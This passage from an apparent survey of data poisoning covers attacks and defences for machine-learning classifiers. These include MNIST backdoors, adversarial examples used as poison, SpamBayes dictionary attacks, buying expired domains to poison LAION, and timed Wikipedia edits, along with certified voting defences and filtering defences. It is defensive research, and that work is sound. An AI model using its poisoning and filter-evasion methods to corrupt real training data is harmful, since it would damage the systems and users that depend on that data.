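| Images used to train the victim | 5,900 | 500 |
| Largest budget | Straight-line distance of 5 | 125 added images (ρ = 25%) |
| More vulnerable version | Weak regularisation | Weak regularisation |
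| Best surrogate | Strong regularisation | Usually regularisation similar to the victim's |
| Random forests | Small changes often succeeded | Quite robust |
| CNN | Not tested | Tested only with poison designed for other classifiers |

Strong regularisation made classifiers of the same type harder to evade and to poison. It shrinks the gradient in the formula, so an attack of a given size has less effect.

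The best surrogates for evasion and poisoning differed because the two attacks' losses behave differently. With weak regularisation, the loss that an evader tries to raise varies a lot between training sets, and an attack that exploits the quirks of one classifier may fail on the next. Strongly regularised surrogates are smoother and avoid this. They worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the data. The poisoner's loss is more stable, so poisoning depends more on whether the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the victim's. In some cases, poison designed for a surrogate did more harm than poison designed for the victim. Lu and colleagues later found the same when they used CNN poison on logistic regression.

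The random forests show that a classifier can resist poisoning and still be vulnerable to evasion. One tree answered "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change its answer. The evasion attack changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross such a threshold in many trees. Poisoned images did much less damage, perhaps because a forest can fit a few unusual training images without changing its answers on others.

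These experiments provide little evidence about CNNs. Demontis and colleagues considered efficient poisoning of neural networks an open problem at the time and did not attempt it directly.

### Combining a poisoned network with an altered input

Evasion and poisoning can also combine to cause a single error. In the earlier number-line example, one poisoned point at 12 moved the boundary from 4 to about 4.45, just short of the input at 4.5. An evader would then have to move the input by only about 0.05 to reach the boundary, instead of the 0.5 needed without the poison.

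In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) studied the trade-off between evasion and poisoning. Evasion visibly changes the input, and poisoning causes errors on other inputs, so an attacker can accept more of one effect to reduce the other. Their attack alternates between a PGD step on the input and retraining the network on the original data mixed with copies of the altered input. The attacker controls the training and supplies the finished network, and so has far more power than one who can only add images to someone else's dataset. The experiments used photographs, skin lesions and traffic signs, but not MNIST.

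On traffic signs, the attackers combined poisoning with an input change limited to 5% of what evasion alone required. This reduced the harm to other inputs by more than 48% compared with poisoning alone. The absolute reduction was small, because poisoning alone had lowered accuracy on other inputs by only 0.27 percentage points.

The gain was clearer in the network's confidence in the wrong answer when the costs were fixed. On images of skin lesions, with each cost limited to 20% of its normal level, evasion alone reached a confidence of about 0.25, poisoning alone about 0.4, and the combined attack more than 0.8.

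To explain such gains, Pang and colleagues model the poisoned part of the input space as a cap cut from a sphere, bulging out from the boundary to reach the target input. If the input moves a share z of the way to the boundary, the cap can be lower. In d dimensions, the volume of a shallow cap then shrinks by a factor of about

(1 − z)^((d + 1)/2).

With nine dimensions, moving the input a fifth of the way leaves only 0.8⁵, or a third, of the volume. But images have thousands of dimensions, and for traffic signs the formula predicts a far larger reduction than the measured one. The model explains why a small movement helps a lot, but it doesn't predict how much.

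Splitting the attack also makes it harder to detect. On photographs in 20 classes, raising the input change from 0 to 35% of its normal level increased one input detector's success rate from 17% to 53% but lowered that of a detector for poisoned networks from 63% to 44%. A defender who relies on one detector may therefore miss attacks that another would catch.

Adversarial training after the poisoning did not reliably remove the planted weakness. On skin lesion images, the combined attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time, while ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with input changes up to 30 times as large.

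### Adversarial examples as training poison

An attacker can also use the evasion algorithm to make poison. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and fixed its weights. They then ran 250 steps of PGD on every training image to raise that network's loss, without changing the labels. The victim trained a network from scratch on the altered images. This method avoids the bilevel problem because the attacker doesn't have to calculate how the victim's weights will respond.

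With a bound of 8/255, the victim's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. With half that bound, it fell to 40.14%. Random noise with the larger bound lowered it only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes mattered much more than their size.

The victim learned features from the altered images but associated them with the wrong labels. For example, PGD might give a photograph of a dog faint features that networks associate with cats. The image is still labeled "dog", so the victim learns to associate these features with dogs and later classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each altered image the label that the first network assigned to it. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

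A weak evasion attack does not necessarily make good poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found images from a 20-step PGD attack ineffective as poison.

Like error-minimising noise, the attack depends on altering nearly all of the data. When a tenth of the images were clean, a network trained on the full mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% for one trained on the clean tenth alone, so the altered images helped slightly. With half the images clean, the altered ones lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points. Fowl and colleagues did not test MNIST.

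### Adversarial training against altered training images

Since small changes to training images can do so much harm, a defence against small changes to test images might also help in training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a result that supports this. Suppose that an attacker moves each training image x to x̂, at a distance of at most ε, and leaves its label correct. The original image is then also within ε of the altered one, so for any classifier

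ℓ(w; x, y) ≤ max of ℓ(w; x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x̂.

Adversarial training on the altered images minimises the average of the right-hand side over the data. If that average is small, the average loss on the original images must be small too, even if the attacker has altered every image.

In their model of the attack, the two classes have means of +1 and −1 on one strong feature, and of +0.01 and −0.01 on each of many weak features. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 20,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data is right 95.8% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 can reverse its relation to the label. The best classifier for the altered data then uses the weak features with the wrong sign and gets only 28.2% of clean inputs right. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one, which raises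 accuracy on clean inputs to 84.1%.

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. Some of their attacks pushed each image towards a wrong class, as those of Fowl and colleagues did, and others made the correct class too easy to recognise. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
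|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| Generator from Feng and colleagues | 15.76 | 82.84 |
| Towards a wrong class, separately for each image | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| Towards the correct class, separately for each image | 61.35 | 86.74 |
| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
| Towards the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 83.18 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 |

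Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy in every case, but it lowered accuracy by more than nine points when there was no attack. Fowl and colleagues also found that it restored accuracy on their poison to 83.01%. The random patterns took a tenth of a minute to make and did more damage than the generator, which took more than 120 hours to train and run, so an attacker who controls all the data evidently does not need a sophisticated method.

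The defender has to choose a bound without knowing the attacker's. If it is too small, the inequality no longer applies, and if it is too large, the defence loses accuracy unnecessarily. An experiment by Tao and colleagues illustrates the problem with images that other researchers had made by joining MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on these images classified them by the digit alone. When the digits no longer matched the labels, accuracy was about 49%, no better than guessing between the two classes. Adversarial training with a bound of 0.3 on every pixel did not help. When Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, accuracy rose to about 90%. But they knew which half of the image was misleading, and a victim of poisoning usually would not.

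Several later papers tried to get around the defence. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu and colleagues (2022) designed their changes against an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), which builds on that work, assumes the attacker's bound is larger than the defender's. Attacks with a larger bound do not contradict the theorem, which covers only attackers whose bound is no larger than the defender's.

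The theorem limits the loss on clean images only if adversarial training makes its own loss small, and an attacker who stays within the bound may be able to prevent that. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) discusses one such attempt, which makes the features of different classes overlap. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on the altered images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals. If the originals were used for ordinary training, some of that gap is the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training.

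*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) describes attacks on the training data that aim to lower a network's accuracy under evasion. Adversarial training with the usual perturbation bound may then fail to provide the intended robustness. A defender who checks only clean accuracy would not notice this failure.

The defence does not extend to most of the other poisoning attacks on MNIST. The theorem assumes correct labels, so it does not cover mislabelled images or the usual backdoors. Adding a white square to a black corner also changes some pixels by 1, well beyond any limit on pixel changes that keeps digits readable. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors worse. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning and reported that the adapted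 version withstood various attacks on image classifiers.

The defence should work better against small changes to training images on MNIST than on photographs, because a bound of 0.3 lowers clean accuracy on MNIST by less than one point. That bound is three times the size of the 0.1 changes that could make a whole set of digits unlearnable. Feng and colleagues' attack on an MNIST CNN would be a natural test, but Tao and colleagues tried the defence against that attack only on photographs.

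## Defences and certified limits on poisoning

Gradient Canceling lowered the MNIST CNN's accuracy about a hundred times as much as the older back-gradient attack, so a defender who tested only against the older one would have badly underestimated the danger. Researchers therefore distinguish empirical defences, which they test against known attacks, from certified defences, which come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget.

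### Filters based on distance

The simplest defence is to delete suspicious images before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such filters for problems with two classes. The sphere filter deletes an image that lies too far from the average image of its labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages. If μ is the average of the image's labelled class and μ′ the average of the other, the filters keep an image x when

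‖x − μ‖ ≤ r and |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s,

where r and s are limits that the defender sets.

Steinhardt and colleagues then bounded the harm from any poison that passes both filters. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss at the trained weights ŵ is at most the combined loss L(clean; ŵ) + ρ · L(poison; ŵ). Training minimises this combined loss, so any other weights w give a value at least as high. If F is the set of labelled images that the filters allow, the clean loss after the attack is therefore at most

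L(clean; w) + ρ · max ℓ(w; x, y) over (x, y) in F.

This bound holds for any weights w, so the defender looks for the w that makes the bound smallest. The search alternates between finding the most harmful permitted image for the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the bound. The images found during the search also make a strong attack, and the gap between the damage it does and the bound shows how far below the bound the true worst case could be.

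Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a linear SVM trained on 13,007 MNIST images of ones and sevens. With filters centred on the true class averages, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even at a poison fraction of 30%. The bound on the worst-case error was 7%. This bound is approximate because it assumes test loss is close to training loss and the filters delete no important clean images. It also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to a CNN.

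A real defender doesn't know the true averages and has to compute them from data that include the poison. On the number line, suppose a filter rejects points more than r from their class mean. If an attacker adds m points at position a to a class of n points with mean μ, the mean moves towards them, and they pass as long as

a − μ ≤ r(1 + m/n).

With ten clean points around 2 and r = 4, a filter with a fixed centre would reject anything above 6. If the filter is instead centred on the average of all the points, three poisoned points at 7.2 can get through together, because they raise that average to about 3.2. With images, moving a class average also rotates the line the slab filter uses. At a poison fraction of 30%, an attack that exploited this raised the SVM's error to 40%. At 5% or less, the averages moved so little that Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digits as resilient.

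### Poison that passes the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters at a poison fraction of 3%, with each filter deleting 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The third deletes images with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, and the fourth deletes images far from their nearest neighbours. The fifth finds the main directions in which the data vary and deletes images that don't fit them.

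The neighbour filter fails if the attacker puts many poisoned images in almost the same place, because each one then has close neighbours. Grouping the images this way need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, if an attacker can produce certain weights with a set of poisoned images, they can produce the same weights without using more images by placing them all at two points, one for each class. The proof assumes a fixed, convex set of permitted images and allows fractional copies. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

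The sphere and slab filters are harder to distort at 3% poisoning, so the attacker searches only for poison that stays within their limits. For the loss filter, the attacker first picks harmful target weights and then uses only images that have a low loss under those weights. If the attack succeeds, the trained weights end up near the target, so the poison has a low loss under them too. Gradient Canceling refines one of these attacks.

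On the Enron emails, the best attack raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used. On all ten MNIST digits, the same attack raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and 13.7% against the loss filter. A different attack, based on the inverse-Hessian gradient, barely affected an SVM trained to tell ones from sevens, as the earlier certificate would suggest. The full set of digits may be easier to poison because it includes similar pairs such as four and nine.

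In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, regularisation made classifiers harder to poison. But Koh and colleagues found that on Enron, with the sphere filter in place, the same poison generally did more damage as the defender's regularisation increased. They suggest that a heavily regularised model cannot fit the clean and poisoned data at the same time, so it fits the clean data less well.

### Filtering by gradient

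Distance between images is only a rough guide to their effect on training. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, used each image's gradient instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Train on all the images.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each image at the trained weights, and the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
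5. If the scores add up to more than a threshold, delete some of the images with the highest scores and start again. Otherwise, stop.

The method relies on clean and poisoned gradients cancelling by the end of training. At a poison fraction of 3%, the average poisoned gradient must therefore be about 33 times as large as the average clean one. Suppose that, along some direction, 100 clean images each have a gradient of 0.03 and three poisoned images each have a gradient of −1. The gradients sum to zero, but each clean image scores 0.0009 and each poisoned image scores 1.

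Real clean gradients are more scattered, and if they vary enough, poisoned gradients can go undetected among them. The guarantee that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for Sever depends on this scatter. With enough data, Sever has at least a 90% chance of returning weights at which the gradient of the true loss is at most on the order of σ√λ, plus an allowance for imperfect training. Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean gradients in every direction, and λ is the share of the data that the attacker controls. The bound does not grow with the number of weights. But a network can have a small gradient at weights that classify badly, so the bound does not guarantee a CNN's accuracy.

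The original tests of Sever used spam and drug-design data. Lu and colleagues tested it on the MNIST CNN, using a version of Sever that deletes as many images as the attacker added, a number a real defender would have to guess. The table gives the accuracy drop from Gradient Canceling in percentage points.

| Poison fraction | Unclipped poison, no defence | Unclipped poison, Sever | Clipped poison, no defence | Clipped poison, Sever |
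|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At 3%, Sever prevented 42% of the damage from unclipped poison but only 26% of the damage from clipped poison, which ordinary image files can hold. At 10%, it prevented 18% and 9%. Even with Sever, clipped poison at 3% did almost four times as much damage as the older TGDA attack did without any defence. Lu and colleagues had not designed their poison to evade Sever, and poison designed to do so might cause more damage.

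### Clipping gradients and detecting backdoors

A defender can also leave the poison in the training set and limit its effect. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, borrowed a training method from privacy research that shortens long gradients and adds noise:

w ← w − (η/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

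Clipping limits the length of each image's gradient to C. Ignoring the noise, training can converge only where the average clipped gradient of the clean images is at most ρC, because the poisoned images cannot cancel a larger one.

To check that poison produces unusual gradients, Hong and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST with two kinds of poison. In one, they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". In the other, they stamped white squares on 1% of the images and labelled those images as coats. The poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones, and the difference grew with the strength of the poison.

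Hong and colleagues tested the defence on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of shopping records, but not on MNIST digits, and the results were mixed. It halved the damage from random wrong labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. Against targeted attacks with several poisoned images, it forced the attacker to use more of them. It did little against the strong attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic.

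Backdoors are particularly hard to detect with filters that examine the finished network. Once a network has learned to classify a seven with a white square as a zero, it gives that label a probability near 1, and the image's gradient almost vanishes, so Sever may give the image a low score. A detector can instead compare the features that the network computes for training images with the same label. Genuine zeros and stamped sevens get the same label for different reasons, so their features may form two groups. However, clean images might also form two groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, so this pattern doesn't prove an attack.

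### A vote that poison cannot easily change

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify individual predictions of ordinary neural networks. The method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule, called a hash, assigns each training image to one of k parts. For MNIST, the program adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. The program trains k networks, each on one part only.
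3. The networks vote on each test image. In a tie, the lower digit wins.

An added image goes into only one part, so it can change only one network's vote. This is true whatever the image contains, but only if the parts are independent. The hash must depend on the image alone, because otherwise one new image could move others between parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that a network with unchanged data always votes the same way. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the images in each part and fixing the random seeds.

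Let N(c) be the number of votes for the winning digit c. Each changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. The answer therefore cannot change as long as the number of added or deleted images is at most

r = ⌊(N(c) − max over j ≠ c of [N(j) + 1(j < c)]) / 2⌋,

where 1(j < c) is 1 if the rival j is the lower digit and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

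Suppose that 800 of 1,200 networks vote for 7 and 400 vote for 1. After 199 changed votes, the count is at worst 601 to 599 and the answer is still 7. After 200, it could be 600 to 600, and the tie would go to 1, so the certificate is 199. If the rival were 9 instead of 1, 7 would win the tie and the certificate would be 200.

An altered image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new pixel sum may put it in a different part. A changed label affects only one vote, since this hash ignores labels. The defender doesn't need the clean data to use the certificate. If the vote on a possibly poisoned training set has a certificate of 199, and the attacker made no more than 199 changes, training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

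A certified answer may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the stated budget. The table gives the results on MNIST. The median certificate is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last two rows show a variant that protects only against changed labels.

| Attack covered | Networks | Average accuracy of one network (%) | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
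|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or deleted images | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 images |
| Added or deleted images | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 images |
| Changed labels | 1,200 | 80.77 | 95.62 | 485 labels |
| Changed labels | 3,000 | 57.65 | 93.90 | 645 labels |

With 3,000 networks, each one learns from about 20 images and classifies only half the test digits correctly. The vote still reaches 93.36% accuracy, presumably because the wrong votes are spread over several digits. Training more networks raises the largest possible certificate, about k/2 for k networks, but leaves each network with fewer images. Training the 1,200 networks one after another on one graphics processor would take about 6.6 hours.

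The certificates are too small to cover most of the attacks in earlier experiments. At a poison fraction of 3%, an attacker adds 1,800 images to the 60,000 in the training set. Even a unanimous vote of 3,000 networks can be certified against only 1,500 added images, so the method certifies no predictions at 3%. The backdoor of Liu and colleagues, which adds 864 images, also exceeds the median certificate.

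Lu and colleagues used their own CNN architecture for the voting networks to measure how much clean accuracy is lost. It fell from 99.13% for a single CNN to 95.53% with 1,200 networks and 93.15% with 3,000. At a poison fraction of 0.8%, certified accuracy was 47.22% with 1,200 networks and 50.01% with 3,000.

They also attacked both systems with Gradient Canceling at 0.8%, which lowered the single CNN's accuracy by 2.77 points and that of the 1,200-network vote by 1.66. The single CNN was still more accurate after the attack, at about 96.4% against 93.9% for the vote. The vote's advantage is that 47.22% of the test images are safe from every attack of that size, including ones not yet invented.

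The certificate also applies to backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit that it protects against them only if the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data. This is because, for a test image with a trigger, the certificate guarantees the answer that those networks would give to the same triggered image.

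### Overlapping parts and a possible limit

Other methods let networks share training images. In bagging, each network trains on a random sample of the data, so one poisoned image may affect several networks, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi compared this with their own method, which trains each network on a separate part of the data. With 60,000 labels, 50 labels per network and 200 changed labels, random sampling would expose 15.4% of the networks to a changed label, and separate parts would expose at most 16.7%. The difference is small, and separate parts give an exact certificate without estimating probabilities from a limited number of networks.

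*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the training data into small parts and uses each part to train several networks, assigned by a fixed plan. A poisoned image can therefore change several votes, but only those of a known group of networks. The certificate adds up the damage from the worst groups instead of assuming that the attacker can choose any votes to change. This can certify predictions against more poisoned images than training each network on its own separate part.

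There may be little room for much larger improvements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean images to classify a given test image correctly, the number of poisoned images that any defence can tolerate among N training images is at most proportional to N/n. If this is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network uses the most data-efficient learning method. For example, if 20 images were enough to train each network, 60,000 images could supply 3,000 useful votes, and a method that learned equally well from 10 images could double that number.

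### Certificates for labels and small pixel changes

An attacker who can change only labels is easier to resist, because the defender can trust the images. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 method by Rosenfeld and colleagues as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training a classifier, and taking the consensus over all possible flips. With two classes and a flip probability of 40%, changing one original label shifts the probability of any outcome by at most 20 percentage points, so it cannot overturn a strong consensus. For linear classifiers, a program can calculate the consensus without training a classifier for every set of flips. On MNIST, the method reduced clean accuracy to below 60% and could not certify most test images against 200 changed labels.

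The voting method for labels does much better. It first learns features from all 60,000 images without their labels, by training a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Each voting network then uses these features and the labels from only its own part of the training set.

Levine and Feizi took this to an extreme with a program that sorted 13,007 training images of ones and sevens into two clusters without using labels, then counted each label as one vote on which cluster contained which digit. The program was 95.5% accurate, and changing up to 5,952 labels (45.8% of the total) could not alter any correct answer. The labels were needed only to identify the clusters, so a majority of correct labels was enough. An attacker who could also change the images might disrupt the clusters.

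Adding random noise to the training images can provide certificates against small pixel changes, but these certificates have been very weak. Levine and Feizi cite a 2020 method whose largest certificate for MNIST restricted to two digits was a straight-line distance of 2, measured over all the pixels of all 13,007 training images together. Turning five black pixels white in a single image is a distance of √5, or about 2.24, which exceeds that limit.

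### Why evasion certificates do not cover poisoning

An evasion certificate guarantees that, for fixed weights, no change to a test image within a given bound changes the prediction. Its proof can be similar to that of a poisoning certificate. Levine and Feizi adapted their poisoning proof from an evasion defence that classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden, and takes a vote. An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the copies that show them, much as a few poisoned images affect only a few networks.

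A guarantee against evasion does not imply one against poisoning, or vice versa. On the number line, with the boundary at 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can move the input at 4.5 into the other class. This certifies the input against evasion, but two poisoned training points at 12 still change the answer. Conversely, a classifier whose boundary is fixed at 4 regardless of the training data cannot be poisoned, but an attacker could still evade it by changing 4.5 to 3.9. Similarly, a unanimous vote of 1,200 networks on one digit does not guarantee how they would vote if an attacker changed a few of its pixels.

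## Larger datasets and deployed systems: how far the digit results carry

MNIST is unusual in several ways that affect poisoning. Most of its images closely resemble many others with the same label, so the correct labels easily outweigh a few wrong ones. The classes are far apart, almost all the labels are correct, and the black background makes a white square in the corner easy to learn as a trigger. Retraining also takes little compute.

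Photographs, email and web text lack most of these features. Some of the features protect a network and others help the attacker, so only experiments can show whether poisoning is easier or harder on other data.

### The same attack on photographs

Lu and colleagues ran their TGDA attack, which trains a generator to make the poison, on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The poison fraction was 3% for both. The table also lists their accuracies as error counts on the 10,000 test images.

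| Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from wrong labels (points) | Drop from TGDA (points) | Errors before and after TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 87 → 198 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 | 3,056 → 3,485 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 505 → 1,059 |

Whether MNIST is harder to poison depends on how the damage is measured. Lu and colleagues concluded that it seems harder, and ResNet-18 did lose five times as many percentage points of accuracy as the MNIST network. But MNIST was the easiest target by relative increase in errors, which the attack multiplied by 2.3 for the MNIST network, 2.1 for ResNet-18 and only 1.14 for the CIFAR-10 CNN.

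The comparison does not show which feature of MNIST matters, because both the images and the networks changed. To attack ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues had to split the data into eight parts and poison each separately, which took 162 hours. Coordinating the poison across all eight parts might do more harm. Simple wrong labels barely affected any of the three networks, so their weakness on MNIST does carry over.

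### Targeted attacks under common conditions

Attacks on chosen inputs look less dependable once the conditions change. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. None of the four uses obviously wrong labels:

- Feature collision is the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives a poisoned image nearly the same features as the target.
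- Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs.
- The clean-label backdoor uses an evasion attack to make images hard to recognise, then adds a trigger patch for the network to rely on.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor uses images without a visible patch whose features match those of a patched image.

The table gives success rates in per cent, mostly from 100 trials each.

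| Conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Common optimiser, with flipped and cropped training images | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned from a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
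| Attacker does not know the victim's architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Every attack became much less effective under at least one ordinary change. Flipping the target photograph horizontally cut the success rate of feature collision to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object from a camera.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks on networks trained from scratch, with 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned and each pixel changed by at most 8/255. Five of the attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials, a rate low enough that ordinary mistakes by the network could account for some of the successes. The exception was Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching method that Lu and colleagues later adapted to lower overall accuracy. It succeeded in 26% of trials on average, and in 45% when the victim network had the same architecture as the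 attacker's. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a different attack did best, at 44%, but that figure comes from only 25 trials and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

These results are consistent with the near-perfect backdoors on MNIST, because Gu and colleagues relabelled their triggered digits and made corner pixels fully white, and the benchmark forbids such large pixel changes.

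The benchmark also assumes that the attacker can get 500 images into the training set. To see how realistic this is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled one website could therefore poison a fair fraction of one class, but a much smaller fraction of a dataset with a thousand classes.

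### A spam filter that learns from its mail

Access is much less of an obstacle with a spam filter, because anyone can send it mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a real filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. They filled spam with ordinary words so that the filter would learn to block legitimate mail. The user correctly labels these messages as spam, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify any labels.

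Suppose a word has appeared in five legitimate messages and no spam. After ten attack messages that contain it, 10 of the 15 messages with that word are spam, so its spam rate rises from zero to 67%. For a word that has appeared in 200 legitimate messages, the same attack raises the rate only to about 5%. The real filter smooths its estimates, but the attack works for the same reason that concentrated wrong labels work on MNIST, because a small amount of poison can form a local majority.

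Barreno and colleagues report what happened to legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of a training inbox, or roughly ten of about 1,000 messages.

| Words in each attack message | Delivered as legitimate (%) | Marked "unsure" (%) | Blocked as spam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| An English dictionary | 66 | 23 | 12 |
| 90,000 common words from online discussions | 47 | 29 | 24 |
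| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6 | 12 | 83 |

This is far more damage than 3% poison did to the MNIST CNN. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of each example. One email can change the scores of 90,000 words, while an MNIST image has only 784 pixels, each with a fixed range. A CNN also does not score each pixel separately.

The attacker could also target one expected message. When the attack messages contained all of its words, the filter blocked that message 86% of the time and marked it "unsure" otherwise. When the attacker guessed half the words correctly, only 5.8% of targets got through as legitimate.

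As a defence, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that clearly reduced accuracy. This removed every dictionary message and restored delivery of legitimate mail to 95%. It caught at most a quarter of the messages aimed at a single target, since those did little harm to other mail. It also made training about a hundred times slower. The same test might miss poisoned digit images that do harm only when there are many of them.

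An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to spam in 2004. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In all these experiments, researchers built the inboxes from archived mail and carried out the attacks themselves.

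### Buying a place in a web dataset

Large image datasets often consist of a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the domains in these lists had expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the replacements.

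An attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to check that people still downloaded the data. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so they did not poison any of them.

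The attacker cannot change the captions, but can buy pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave a chosen photograph the intended label. In a second test, the attack caused a filter for sexual content to flag a chosen harmless image more than 90% of the time.

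Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack. Volunteers usually revert malicious edits within minutes, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the live page.

Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. A dataset can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Wikipedia can randomise the order of its snapshots or delay new edits. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hash checks. But hashes also reject harmless changes such as resizing, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

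### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures.

A speculator had bought one domain that hosted images for CC3M, a dataset of about three million images, and answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after that got corrupted training data, but nothing suggests that the owner meant to influence a classifier. Two other domains looked suspicious at first, but their owners had merely let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

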